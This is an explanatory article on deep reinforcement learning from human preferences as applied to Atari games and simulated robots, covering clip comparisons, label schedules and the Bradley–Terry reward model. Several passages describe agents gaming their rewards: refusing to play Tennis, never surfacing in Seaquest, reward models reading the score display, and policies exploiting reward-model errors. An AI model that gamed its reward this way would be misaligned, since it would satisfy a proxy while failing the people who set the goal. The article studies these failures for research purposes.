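# Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences on Atari and simulated robotics

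## Teaching an agent that starts from random behaviour

Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences is a method for training a computer program to do a task when nobody has written a formula for doing it well. A person watches pairs of short video clips of the program's behaviour and picks the better clip from each pair. A neural network learns from those choices to predict what the person would prefer, and the program practises until the network predicts that the person would like its behaviour. In June 2017, six researchers at the AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind published the version that made the method widely known, with experiments on Atari video games and simulated robots. Developers later used the same idea to train chatbots, calling it reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits it with the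 success of ChatGPT.

The 2017 agents started out acting at random, with no skill. Chatbots learn to imitate human writing before people compare their answers, so the early experiments were a rather different test of learning from human preferences.

### Agents, actions and rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error in an environment such as a video game. At each step, it receives an observation (such as the current screen), takes an action (such as a joystick movement) and gets a numerical reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on an observation. Most policies give each available action a probability, so the agent sometimes does something it usually wouldn't. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights so that actions that led to more reward become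 more probable.

Lambert's introductory example is a thermostat that observes the room temperature, switches a heater on or off, and earns a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. At first it switches the heater at random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many attempts, the policy learns to switch the heater on when the room is cold, because doing so earns more reward.

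An agent that pursued only the next reward would perform poorly. In the Atari game Seaquest, the player's submarine collects divers and has to surface before its air runs out, so the benefit of turning back comes long after the decision. Reinforcement learning algorithms therefore maximise a discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one.

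Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, formally define the problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, a reward function and a discount factor. Nearly all of these describe the world and how it behaves, but the reward function specifies what the designer wants.

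### The games and the simulated robots

In *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues built software around an emulator of the Atari 2600, a 1977 home console, to turn its games into reinforcement learning problems. The agent receives a screen of 160 by 210 pixels in 128 colours and chooses among 18 joystick actions. The reward is typically the change in score since the previous frame. Outside companies had written the games for human players, so researchers could not have shaped them to suit an algorithm, and the emulator could run them up to a hundred times faster than real time. The games soon became a standard test. According to *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), DeepMind's Deep Q-Networks was the first algorithm to reach human-level control in a large fraction of them.

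How well random play does depends heavily on the game. Bellemare and colleagues compared an agent that pressed buttons at random with a beginner who had never played Atari. In Seaquest, the random agent averaged 108 points and the beginner 156. In Zaxxon, a shooting game, the random agent scored 0 and the beginner 820. An agent that starts from random behaviour has to happen to do something worth repeating before it can improve, and this occurs far less often in Zaxxon than in Seaquest.

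The robot tasks run in MuJoCo, a physics engine that computes how jointed bodies move and touch. The 2017 paper used eight of these tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to running on four legs. A typical robot is the Hopper, a single leg in a two-dimensional world, with a torso, a thigh, a lower leg and a foot. In the documentation of Gymnasium, a public library of test environments, the Hopper's observation is a list of 11 numbers and its action is three torques, one for each hinge. The robot's policy works from these numbers, while the person judging it sees only a video.

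### Where a hand-written reward goes wrong

Atari games come with a score, but someone has to design one for a robot. The default reward for Gymnasium's Hopper gives 1 point for every step in which the body stays within a "healthy" range, adds the forward speed, and subtracts 0.001 times a measure of motor effort. Each term is a guess about what good hopping involves, and training pushes the robot towards whatever behaviour scores highest, even if the designer didn't intend it.

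Even a real game score can reward the wrong thing. Bellemare and colleagues found that in Tennis a policy that did nothing scored higher than their learning agents, because refusing to play avoids losing points.

The problem gets worse as the task gets vaguer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear how to write that function. A simple substitute will often produce behaviour that maximises the reward without satisfying the person who wrote it. The paper links this to a wider concern, raised by Stuart Russell and Nick Bostrom among others, that the objectives people give to AI systems may not match their values.

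A backflip is a milder case, since anyone can recognise one and a programmer can, with effort, describe one. In *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI's post announcing the work, the team reported spending two hours on a backflip reward for the Hopper. Their formula multiplied the speed of backward rotation by the sum of one, 0.3 times the height, 0.1 times the motor power and 0.05 times the backward speed. The robot did flip, though in the team's opinion much less elegantly than a robot trained on human comparisons. That opinion comes from the people who invented the comparison method and concerns a single pair of animations. The difference in time is more telling, because the evaluator who trained the other robot needed less than an hour.

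Copying a human demonstration requires no reward formula, but it works only where a human can do the task. Few people could control three hinge torques well enough to make a simulated robot do a somersault.

### What the 2017 project set out to do

Paul Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei were at OpenAI; Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg were at DeepMind. They wanted a method for tasks that have no well-specified reward function, and they set four requirements for it:

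- The evaluator, meaning the person who compares the clips, need only *recognise* the desired behaviour and need not be able to demonstrate it.
- The evaluator need not be an expert.
- The method must scale to large problems.
- It must use little of the evaluator's feedback.

The experiments test the second requirement, that non-experts can teach the agent, less fully than the announcements implied. In DeepMind's companion post, *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote that 30 minutes of feedback from a non-expert was enough in some cases, and gave the backflip as an example of what the system could learn. Christiano and colleagues state that they supplied the feedback for the backflip and the other new behaviours themselves. Contractors who knew nothing of the algorithm did judge most of the standard tasks, with written guidance on what good play looked like.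 This is evidence that non-experts can teach a known task from instructions, but the experiments did not test whether they can teach a new behaviour they came up with themselves.

None of the four aims was new, and researchers had been training agents on human ratings and rankings for years. In 2012 and 2014, Riad Akrour and colleagues used the same basic approach of asking a person which behaviour is better, inferring a reward and optimising it. Their tasks were small, with four degrees of freedom or a handful of discrete states, and they could assume that the reward was a weighted sum of hand-coded features. They also asked people to compare whole attempts, while Christiano and colleagues asked about clips of one to two seconds. Christiano and colleagues report gathering about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group with less than ten times the human time.

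The method of asking about short clips came from Aaron Wilson and colleagues, also in 2012. They assumed that the person had an ideal policy in mind and that the reward measured distance from it, again in hand-coded features. They simulated the human answers by drawing them from the same statistical model that the algorithm assumed, so the experiments could not show whether real people's answers would work. They also relied on being able to reset the system to any state, so two clips could start from the same position. In the 2017 experiments, the clips generally start from different situations, and the evaluator has to compare them despite that difference.

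The most similar earlier method is probably TAMER, which W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009. A person scores the agent's actions as it takes them, a model learns to predict the scores, and the agent uses the predictions to choose its actions. TAMER's tasks were much simpler, and an agent could find a good policy for them fairly quickly.

Quick learning mattered because giving feedback takes a person's time. A human judge's approval can be used directly as the reward, and some earlier systems learned only while a trainer was giving feedback. But Atari agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of play, which an emulator can run much faster than a person can watch. OpenAI reported that even the backflip took about 70 hours of simulated experience. Christiano and colleagues concluded that the amount of feedback had to fall by several orders of magnitude, and they designed most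 of their method to achieve this.

### Act, compare, fit

The method uses two neural networks, a policy and a reward model, which the 2017 paper calls the reward predictor. Given what the agent observes and does, the reward model outputs a number that replaces the missing reward. Three processes run in parallel.

1. **Act.** The policy plays the game or moves the robot, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect as much of the reward model's output as possible.
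2. **Compare.** The software cuts pairs of clips from the recorded behaviour and shows them to the evaluator, who answers that the left is better, that the right is better, that they tie, or "can't tell".
3. **Fit.** Supervised learning adjusts the reward model so that, within each pair, the clip the evaluator preferred tends to have the higher total reward.

An evaluator compares recordings of the agent, the reward model is fitted to the evaluator's answers, and the updated model goes back to the agent. None of these processes waits for the others to finish a full round, so the agent keeps practising while the evaluator is still making comparisons, and its reward changes as the answers come in.

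When a simulated robot starts learning to backflip, its clips come from a random policy, so the evaluator may be choosing between two falls, one of which happens to tip backwards. That answer alone provides little information. But the reward model learns from it and rewards tipping backwards throughout later practice, so the policy drifts towards that movement and the next clips show better attempts. After about 900 answers, the robot could flip, land upright and flip again.

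The reward model saves human effort by scoring every step of practice, of which a person reviews only around 0.1 per cent, according to Leike and colleagues. The danger is that it has to extrapolate when the agent's behaviour is unlike anything in the clips so far, and an agent in training is very good at finding behaviour that the model scores too highly.

### Random networks and pretrained ones

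These agents learn "from scratch" in the sense that the policy and the reward model both start with random weights and neither is pretrained on human behaviour. The researchers still relied on earlier work. They used algorithm settings that had already worked well on standard tasks with the true reward, and their seven Atari games were the ones DeepMind had used in its first deep learning work on Atari in 2013. They were mostly testing whether comparisons could replace the true reward in tasks that reinforcement learning was already known to handle.

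Two years later, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, including Christiano, Brown and Amodei, 2019) applied human comparisons to text. The policy began as a copy of GPT-2, a network with 774 million parameters that had learned to predict the next word of text from the web, so it could already write passable English. This starting point is called a behavioural prior, meaning a policy that imitates people before it learns what they prefer.

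Training could make a good starting model worse, so the group added a penalty for moving away from it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from the original. It is the average, over text that the new policy writes, of the logarithm of the new policy's probability for that text divided by the original's. The KL penalty subtracts a multiple β of this divergence from the reward, so text that the original model would hardly ever have written needs a much higher score to be worth writing.

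Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy in the region where the reward model's scores are still valid. In their style tasks, evaluators judged only the style, and the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic by holding the policy close to the original model. The group noted that optimising a sentiment score without such a constraint would produce incoherent text. The penalty has since become routine. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats it as part of the usual recipe for RLHF, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) justifies it by the risk that a policy will exploit errors in the reward model. Lambert finds it in most implementations as of 2026.

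*Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) argues that a uniform KL penalty discourages exploration even where the original model was uncertain, and that weighting the penalty by that model's certainty worked better on an arithmetic task.

The 2017 experiments fall between ordinary reinforcement learning and this later practice. Lambert contrasts the two in a table; with the 2017 agents added, the comparison looks like this:

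| | Ordinary reinforcement learning | The 2017 agents | RLHF for language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy at the start | Random | Random | Pretrained on human text |
| Source of the reward | The environment | A model fitted to comparisons | A model fitted to comparisons |
| Reward given for | Often each step | Each step | Usually a whole response |
| Next situation depends on the action | Yes | Yes | Usually not; prompts come from a fixed set |
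| Penalty for leaving the starting policy | None | None | Usually a KL penalty |

Adding the KL penalty from the last row would not have fixed the 2017 set-up, because an agent that starts at random has only random behaviour to stay close to. A KL penalty towards uniformly random actions is mathematically equivalent to a bonus for varied actions. Christiano and colleagues did use such a bonus to encourage exploration, but it cannot keep an agent close to sensible behaviour it has never had.

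The prior may also change how long people have to keep labelling. In the style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues trained a reward model entirely on samples from the original language model, then froze it. Evaluators liked the result about as well as when labelling continued throughout training. On summarisation, however, evaluators preferred the policy trained with continued labelling 71 per cent of the time. The group suggested that the style tasks may need very little data. It also warned that a reward model becomes less trustworthy as the policy moves further from the samples the model learned from. An agent that starts from random play has to move a very long way from its early samples.

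The Atari and robot experiments are a harder test of the method than its later uses usually are. The agent starts without a behavioural prior, so the comparisons have to move it beyond random behaviour, define the whole task, and keep correcting the reward model as the agent's behaviour changes. The experiments test how much of this can be done with a few hundred or a few thousand judgements of short clips.

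## Preparing the environment and collecting comparisons

The experiments can only show what a few thousand judgements achieve if the agent has no other way to learn its goal. The standard Atari games and robot tasks contain several clues to the goal. A robot's episode (one attempt at the task) ends when the robot falls over. A game ends when the player runs out of lives, and the screen shows the score throughout. Christiano and colleagues removed these clues before collecting any comparisons.

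The environment still computed its own reward, or true score, but the agents did not see it. The researchers used this score to measure the agents and to run a synthetic oracle, a program that replaces the human evaluator and always picks the clip with the higher true score. The oracle answers instantly, so they used it instead of people to test their design choices, repeating an experiment several times with one choice changed.

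### Removing clues about the goal

A reinforcement learning agent expects no reward after an episode ends. If its rewards are mostly positive, it learns to keep the episode going, and if they are mostly negative, it learns to finish quickly. Neither behavior requires any knowledge of the task. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) gives the example of Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of blocks. An agent that gets 1 point for every step it stays alive and 0 when it dies reaches a high score, because it has to keep hitting the ball to stay alive. A reward model that had only learned to output positive numbers might therefore appear to have learned Breakout.

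Losing a single life also gives the agent information about how well it is playing. *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017) found that an agent improved much faster at Breakout when every lost life ended the episode than when episodes lasted until the game was over. In Seaquest, the same signal made early training more stable and improved overall performance.

Christiano and colleagues hid life losses and game endings from the Atari agents. The emulator still restarted after each game, but the agent experienced one continuous game. In the robot tasks, they replaced early endings with a penalty for leaving the permitted range, for example by falling over. The agent had to learn about this penalty from the comparisons. The synthetic oracle for Atari also counted a penalty at the end of each game, except in Pong.

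The appendix to *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* is inconsistent about whether agents were signalled when they lost a life or an episode ended. It says they were not, but it also lists ending an episode when a life is lost among the agents' standard settings. That line may describe only the baseline agents, which trained on the true score. A follow-up paper, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), states that its agents received neither signal.

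Hiding the ends of episodes prevents them from revealing information about the reward, but it also changes the task, because dying becomes only a brief interruption in an endless game. In Seaquest, Ibarz and colleagues found that their agents never learned to bring the submarine up for air. An agent that stays down can spend the extra time shooting enemies, and when it runs out of air it receives a small penalty and continues in a new game. The extra points outweighed the penalty.

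The score display is a more obvious leak. The oracle prefers the clip in which the score rises more, so a reward model that could see the display could predict the oracle's answers from it without learning anything about submarines or divers. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, found a Seaquest reward model that worked this way. It had learned from the true score rather than from comparisons, but the same shortcut is available in both cases. When they blurred one region of the screen at a time, the score display was the region that most consistently affected the model's output. When they removed the display, the output became much noisier.

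In Breakout, the position of the ball mattered most. Removing the score made no difference because the game updates its display one step after the player earns the points, too late to help the model. Michaud and colleagues recommended removing the score from any Atari test of reward learning.

Christiano and colleagues blacked out the score in all seven of their Atari games. They also covered the enemy ship count in BeamRider, a shooting game, and the speedometer in Enduro, a racing game, because both could have substituted for the score. The ship count changes when the agent shoots down a ship, and Enduro awards points at a rate proportional to the car's speed.

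The score has to be blanked in the same way in the agent's view and in any recordings it trains on. Ibarz and colleagues also trained their agents on recordings of a human player, but accidentally blanked the score slightly differently in the recordings than in the agent's view. This mismatch cut the agent's score to zero in the games that relied most on the recordings.

Last, the researchers removed the penalties for large torques from the robots' default rewards, such as the motor effort term in the Hopper's reward. A video shows how a robot moves but not how hard its motors are working, so comparisons could not have taught the agent about these penalties. Removing them makes the true score a fairer measure of what the agent could have learned, but it also means the robot experiments leave out a situation that is likely to come up in practice, where something the person cares about doesn't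 show on the screen.

### Short clips

The robot clips last 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 simulation steps depending on the robot. The Atari clips last 25 agent steps, or about 1.7 seconds. An agent step is one decision by the agent, which in Atari covers four frames of the game.

Christiano and colleagues noticed that people needed a while to understand the situation in very short clips. With longer clips, the time they took grew roughly in proportion to the length. The team tried to use the shortest clips for which this was true, so that evaluators wouldn't spend most of their time working out what was happening.

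To test the value of using clips, the researchers replaced them with single time steps on the robot tasks and kept the number of labels (recorded judgements) at 700. The agents did much worse, and the team concluded that matching the original results would have taken significantly more comparisons. Longer clips were more useful per label but less useful per frame. A label for a 60-step clip is one judgement on the sum of 60 rewards, so it doesn't show which steps earned them.

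Whether clips are better than single frames therefore depends on how long people take to judge each. Single frames would be better if people could judge one in a sixtieth of the time a clip takes, but the team reports that comparing short clips was nearly as fast as comparing individual moments. This claim comes from working with evaluators, not from the test, because the oracle needs no time to judge. The team did not run the test on Atari, where the reward model needs several consecutive frames as input.

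*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) supports the finding. The researchers trained a simulated running robot, Cheetah, to satisfy two programmed evaluators with conflicting preferences. They gave each evaluator 300 comparisons and tested clips of 1, 35 and 50 steps. Agents with shorter clips learned faster at first but stopped improving after about 200,000 steps, while those with 50-step clips kept improving and overtook them. The algorithm is quite different from the 2017 one, so the advantage of clips on simulated robots is probably not specific to either algorithm.

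A clip can still be too short to judge. In Qbert, where the player hops around a pyramid changing the colour of its blocks, the 2017 agent trained on human labels failed to beat the first level. Christiano and colleagues suspected that this was because short clips of the game are confusing and hard to evaluate.

### Four answers instead of a score

The evaluator answers with the arrow keys. Left and right choose a clip, up means a tie and down means "can't tell". The software records a full vote for a chosen clip or half a vote for each clip in a tie, and discards "can't tell" answers. OpenAI released an open-source version of the interface, RL-Teacher, as a small web application that works with several reinforcement learning algorithms.

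"Tie" and "can't tell" mean different things. In the Pendulum task, where the agent has to keep a pole upright, the researchers told evaluators to expect many ties, because the pole had often fallen in both clips, and many "can't tell" answers, because it was often off screen. A tie still helps train the reward model, since it indicates that the two clips should have similar total rewards. Ties were fairly common in Atari games that rarely award points, but they never made up a large majority of the labels.

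*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) tested how much it helps to let evaluators declare ties or skip pairs, using simulated evaluators with various human failings to train robots. On the Quadruped, a four-legged robot and one of the harder tasks, the agent learned better from an evaluator that could declare ties than from an oracle that always picked a winner. It also learned better from an evaluator that skipped pairs in which neither clip showed much of the desired behaviour. The likely reason is that an evaluator who has to choose between two almost identical clips gives a confident label even though the difference is meaningless.

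Christiano and colleagues asked people which clip was better instead of asking for a numerical score for each, mainly because people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them, especially on the robot tasks and on new behaviours such as the backflip.

The researchers also tested whether learning from comparisons is harder than learning from exact rewards. The oracle supplied the total reward of each clip, and the reward model learned to predict it. These totals contain strictly more information than comparisons, because they show both which clip is better and by how much. But on the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better. The researchers attribute this to the size of the rewards varying a lot, which makes the totals hard to fit, whereas a comparison only requires the model to get the order right.

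On Atari, the team avoided this difficulty by clipping the rewards, so the model effectively had to predict only whether a reward was positive or negative. Comparisons and scores gave significantly different results from game to game, but neither was consistently better. Because the oracle's scores were perfect, the test doesn't show how well people's scores would have worked. If people are as inconsistent at scoring as the team found, comparisons would have looked better with human evaluators.

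The disadvantage of comparisons is that they don't record how much better one clip is. Ibarz and colleagues point out that a choice between rewards of 10 and 11 produces the same label as a choice between 10 and 100. The reward model can learn the difference only if its training data includes other pairs that link the small reward to the large one. They think this also contributed to the failure in Seaquest, where the comparisons did not show how much more surfacing with all the divers is worth than shooting enemies.

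### The contractors' instructions

In their written guidance, Christiano and colleagues told the contractors to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and to consider only what they saw in the clip. They then set out what counted as good for each task:

- **Ant** (a four-legged robot): standing upright comes first. Failing that, the centre of the robot should be as high as possible. If both robots are upright, or neither is, the one moving faster to the right wins.
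- **Reacher** (a robot arm with a target): the tip of the arm should be as close to the target as possible. Staying at a medium distance for the whole clip is better than being near for part of it and far away for the rest.
- **Seaquest**: shooting fish and enemy submarines is good, and so is picking up divers. Running out of air or getting hit is very bad.

These instructions are close to a reward function written in English. The Ant rule, for example, has a main criterion, a fallback and a tie-breaker. The rules could be more helpful than the true score. The researchers credit the rule about standing upright for the Ant learning better from human labels than from the oracle's.

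For Atari, the contractors first had to play the game for five minutes, because it is often hard to tell from short clips what a game is about. The researchers also told them to ignore how an agent had got into its situation, including whether it had more lives or had reached a later level. They were to treat a clip as average play if the agent was already dead when the clip began, and as definitely bad if the agent died during it.

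These rules matter because the reward model is trained to predict each answer from the two clips alone. If an evaluator preferred a clip of clumsy play because that agent was on a harder level, the model would learn to give clumsy play a higher reward. Similarly, the rule about dead agents puts the penalty on the moment of death instead of the seconds after it, when the agent can no longer do anything.

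### When to collect the labels

In the robot tasks, a quarter of the labels came from clips of the untrained policy, or 175 of the 700 in the main experiments. In Atari, 500 of the 5,500 labels came from such clips. The sample command that OpenAI published with RL-Teacher also specifies 175 labels.

These early labels let the reward model train before the policy starts to optimise its output. For Atari, the researchers trained the reward model for 200 epochs (passes through the data) before training the policy, because a policy that learned bad behaviour from an untrained reward model might never recover.

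The remaining labels arrive at a declining rate. In Atari, after T steps of training, the rate is roughly proportional to

5,000,000 / (T + 5,000,000).

The labelling rate has halved after 5 million steps, and by the end of a 50-million-step run it is one eleventh of its starting value. The number of later labels collected by step T is therefore proportional to ln((T + 5,000,000) / 5,000,000). This gives ln 2, or about 0.69, for the first 5 million steps and ln 11, or about 2.40, for the whole run, so about 29 per cent of the later labels fall in the first tenth of training. Only about 4 per cent fall in the last tenth.

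After collecting 500 initial labels, Ibarz and colleagues used the same formula to spread another 6,300 over 50 million agent steps, with about 1,820 in the first 5 million steps and 250 in the last 5 million. The 2017 version collected slightly more of its labels early, because its rate fell only once every 5 million frames. If each stage kept the rate it started with, the first stage would have received about 34 per cent of the labels. The robot tasks used 2 million in place of 5 million, so their rate fell faster.

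The reward model has to be good from the start, but it also has to stay accurate as the agent improves and reaches new situations, so the researchers didn't collect all the labels at the beginning.

The schedule was only approximate with human evaluators because the contractors worked at uneven speeds. On the Hopper, one contractor departed from the usual schedule, and the researchers blame this for the robot's irregular progress. They also list uneven labelling as a possible reason why agents trained on human labels often did slightly worse on Atari than those trained on the oracle's. If an evaluator labels many clips in one sitting, most of the labels cover one stage of the agent's training. In the follow-up, human evaluators labelled new clips about every six hours, after the agent had taken another 1.2 million steps.

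It isn't clear that the declining labeling rate was important. Lee and colleagues compared declining, constant and increasing rates with the same total number of labels, and in most of their environments neither the declining nor the increasing rate did much better than the constant one. But they tested this on PEBBLE, an algorithm whose agents explore before receiving any labels, trying to reach situations that are as varied as possible. These agents' first clips are more varied than those of a random policy, which limits how far the result applies to the 2017 agents.

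An evaluator can convey little by choosing between clips of random behaviour, and letting the agent explore before labelling begins makes up for this. Adikari and colleagues did so, and when they removed the exploration phase, the Cheetah learned faster at first but ended up with a lower score. The 2017 method had no such phase, and up to a quarter of its labels went to clips of random movement from untrained agents.

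### Choosing which pairs to show

The recorded behaviour contains far more possible pairs of clips than anyone could judge, so Christiano and colleagues tried to select the pairs for which the reward model's predictions were most uncertain. Their reward model was an ensemble of three networks, each trained on a different random sample of the labels. The software drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, used each network to predict which clip the evaluator would prefer, and showed the evaluator the pairs on which the three predictions varied most.

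For example, suppose three networks estimate the probability that the evaluator will prefer the left clip. For one pair of clips, their estimates are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. These can't all be right, so the evaluator's answer will correct at least some of the networks. For a second pair, all three estimates are 0.5, so the networks agree, and the evaluator would probably call it a tie. The variance is about 0.11 for the first pair and zero for the second, so the software would pick the first.

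The software picked the pairs of clips that the networks disagreed about most. The researchers called this a crude approximation of the ideal, which is to pick the pair whose answer is expected to improve the agent most. The networks might disagree most about a strange clip that the agent will never produce again. When the researchers picked pairs at random instead, the agents did better on some tasks.

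Ibarz and colleagues dropped the ensemble and chose clips at random. They found that selecting by disagreement did not improve results on Atari and slowed updates to the reward model.

The results on simulated robots are more favourable. Lee and colleagues gave the Quadruped 2,000 labels and compared several ways of choosing pairs. Selecting by disagreement or by entropy, which measures how unsure a single network is, beat random selection. The evaluators declared more ties on these uncertain pairs, but the agents still learned more from them. Selecting pairs to cover the widest range of situations was no better than random selection, and it was slower.

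Adikari and colleagues also chose the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times larger than they needed. This consistently outperformed random selection on Cheetah, but the gain was small compared with the effect of using longer clips.

The robot networks in these later tests received measurements such as joint positions, while the Atari networks had to learn from pixels, which may explain some of the difference. Selecting uncertain pairs seems worth trying when the inputs are simple and labels are expensive. On Atari, the extra networks added training time and brought no reliable improvement, so random selection was a sensible choice.

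## Turning comparisons into a reward function

The evaluator judges whole clips, but the policy needs a reward at every step. Christiano and colleagues therefore treated the reward as a hidden quantity that explains the evaluator's choices. A formula turns the reward model's outputs into a prediction of which clip the evaluator will choose. Training brings these predictions closer to the evaluator's actual choices, without giving the model the correct reward for any step.

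### Predicting a choice

Write r̂(o, a) for the reward model's output when the agent observes o and takes action a. The hat marks it as an estimate. Add up r̂ over all the steps of the first clip to get a total, R₁, and do the same for the second clip to get R₂. The predicted probability that the evaluator prefers the first clip is

P(1 beats 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)),

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Only the difference between the totals matters. If they are equal, the probability is 0.5, and each extra point of difference multiplies the odds by e.

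Suppose the predicted rewards total 2.0 for the first clip and 0.5 for the second. The predicted probability that the evaluator chooses the first clip is then exp(2.0) / (exp(2.0) + exp(0.5)) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65) = 0.818. An Atari clip has 25 steps, so the gap of 1.5 averages only 0.06 per step.

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published this formula in 1952 to rank things from paired comparisons. It is closely related to the Elo system in chess, which uses the difference between two players' ratings to estimate the chance that one will beat the other. Here, clips take the place of players, and each clip's rating is the sum of the rewards for its steps.

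Because the sum is undiscounted, the formula assumes that evaluators don't care when in the clip something good happens. It also assumes, more doubtfully, that they judge only the reward collected during the clip. In Pong, a clip that ends just before the ball passes the opponent includes no reward for that point, but a person might well prefer it. One reviewer, in the reviews published by the machine learning conference NIPS (2017), suspected that people judge by something closer to value, meaning the reward an agent can expect from its current situation onwards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, note that most recent work still relies on summed reward, although some researchers now doubt it and propose a model based on regret, roughly how far the behaviour falls short of the best the agent could have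 done.

### Learning from the answers

Call the votes that the software records for the two clips μ₁ and μ₂, so a choice of the first clip gives 1 and 0, and a tie gives one half each. Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss,

loss = −Σ [μ₁ log P(1 beats 2) + μ₂ log P(2 beats 1)],

where Σ adds up the terms for all the stored comparisons and log is the natural logarithm. When the evaluator picks a winner, one of the two terms disappears, and the loss for that comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual answer. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing, and a confident wrong one costs a lot.

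The researchers adjusted the probability before computing the loss. People press the wrong key or lose concentration at some steady rate, even when one clip is obviously better, but under the formula mistakes become vanishingly rare as the gap between the clips grows. The researchers therefore assumed that the evaluator answers at random 10 per cent of the time. Half of those random answers go to each clip, so the adjusted probability is 0.9P + 0.05. In the example, 0.818 becomes 0.786, and the loss is 0.24 if the evaluator chooses the first clip and 1.54 if the evaluator chooses the second.

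The adjustment matters most when the predicted probability is close to 0 or 1. If the totals differ by 10, the original formula gives a contrary answer a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and a single such answer adds about 10 to the loss. With the adjustment, it adds 3.0. The effect on training is even larger, because the gradient pushing the two totals together drops from near its maximum to almost zero. One mistaken answer therefore no longer distorts a reward that hundreds of other answers support.

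Assuming that evaluators answer at random 10 per cent of the time implies that 5 per cent of their labels are wrong, because half of the random answers are right by luck. Ibarz and colleagues kept the same adjustment and found mistake rates of 5 to 10 per cent in their experiments with human evaluators, so the assumption was reasonable, if slightly generous to the evaluators.

For a tie, the loss is lowest, at log 2 (0.693), when the model gives each clip a probability of one half. With the totals from the example, the loss would be 0.89, so training would push the two totals closer together.

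A label doesn't show which steps in a clip mattered, so it pushes the predicted reward of every step by the same amount. The network learns which steps matter only by seeing many clips. In Seaquest, open water appears in both preferred and rejected clips, so the pushes on its reward roughly cancel. A submarine exploding appears mostly in rejected clips, so its predicted reward keeps falling.

### What the labels leave undetermined

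Adding the same constant to the reward of every step does not change the formula's result. Both clips have the same number of steps, so their totals change by the same amount and the difference between them stays the same. Comparisons between clips of equal length therefore cannot reveal the constant.

Adding a constant to the reward at every step is harmless if every episode has the same length, because it adds the same amount to the total for every possible behaviour. But it can change the best strategy if the agent can end an episode early. Suppose one reward model gives a robot −0.2 per step for walking and −0.5 for stumbling, and another gives 0.8 and 0.5. Both models predict the same answer to every comparison. If the episode ends when the robot falls over, the first model makes falling immediately the best strategy, since it stops the losses, while the second makes it worth staying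 upright and walking. Christiano and colleagues removed these episode endings, which also made the method's inability to determine the constant harmless.

Breakout is one of several tasks where a point for every step alive is enough to produce a high score. According to the documentation of imitation, a software library for learning from demonstrations and preferences, agents can learn two standard test tasks from the sign of the reward alone. With any constant positive reward, an agent learns to balance the pole in CartPole, and with a constant negative one, it learns to reach the top in MountainCar, where success ends the episode. By default, the library does not allow the 2017 method to run on tasks with variable episode lengths. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) reports a similar effect for agents that learn from demonstrations. In five robot tasks where longer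 episodes went with better behaviour, a reward formula that could only be positive did much better than the alternatives, which suggested that much of the learning came from the reward's sign.

Comparing clips of different lengths could in principle determine the constant. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that if people's mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, unlimited comparisons between behaviours of any length determine the reward of every step that can occur. The proof allows comparisons between a single step and nothing at all, which evaluators in these experiments never saw. The paper leaves open what happens when all clips must have a minimum or maximum length.

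More surprisingly, the same paper shows that an evaluator who makes mistakes can reveal more than one who never does. Preferring a clip 82 per cent of the time implies a reward gap of about 1.5, and preferring it 99 per cent of the time implies a gap of about 4.6. A perfect evaluator, such as the synthetic oracle, always prefers the better clip, however large the gap is, and so reveals only the order. Human evaluators do make mistakes, but measuring gaps from those mistakes would require many answers about the same pair and errors of exactly the right form. A few thousand labels spread over different pairs provide neither.

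This is why the labels can't distinguish a pair with rewards 10 and 11 from a pair with rewards 10 and 100, because a predicted gap of 3 fits both equally well. Intermediate pairs help because the gaps add up. If the model has learned that 11 beats 10, 50 beats 11 and 100 beats 50, it has to place 100 well above 10. But the size of that gap depends on how many distinguishable steps the training data contains between them, and only loosely on the real difference in reward.

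### Fixing the scale

Labels from an oracle don't determine the overall scale of the reward. Once the model orders every pair correctly, doubling all its outputs lowers the loss further. For example, doubling the gap between two clips' predicted total rewards from 1.5 to 3 lowers the loss on that pair from 0.20 to 0.05 under the unadjusted formula. Only the methods for preventing overfitting stop the outputs from growing.

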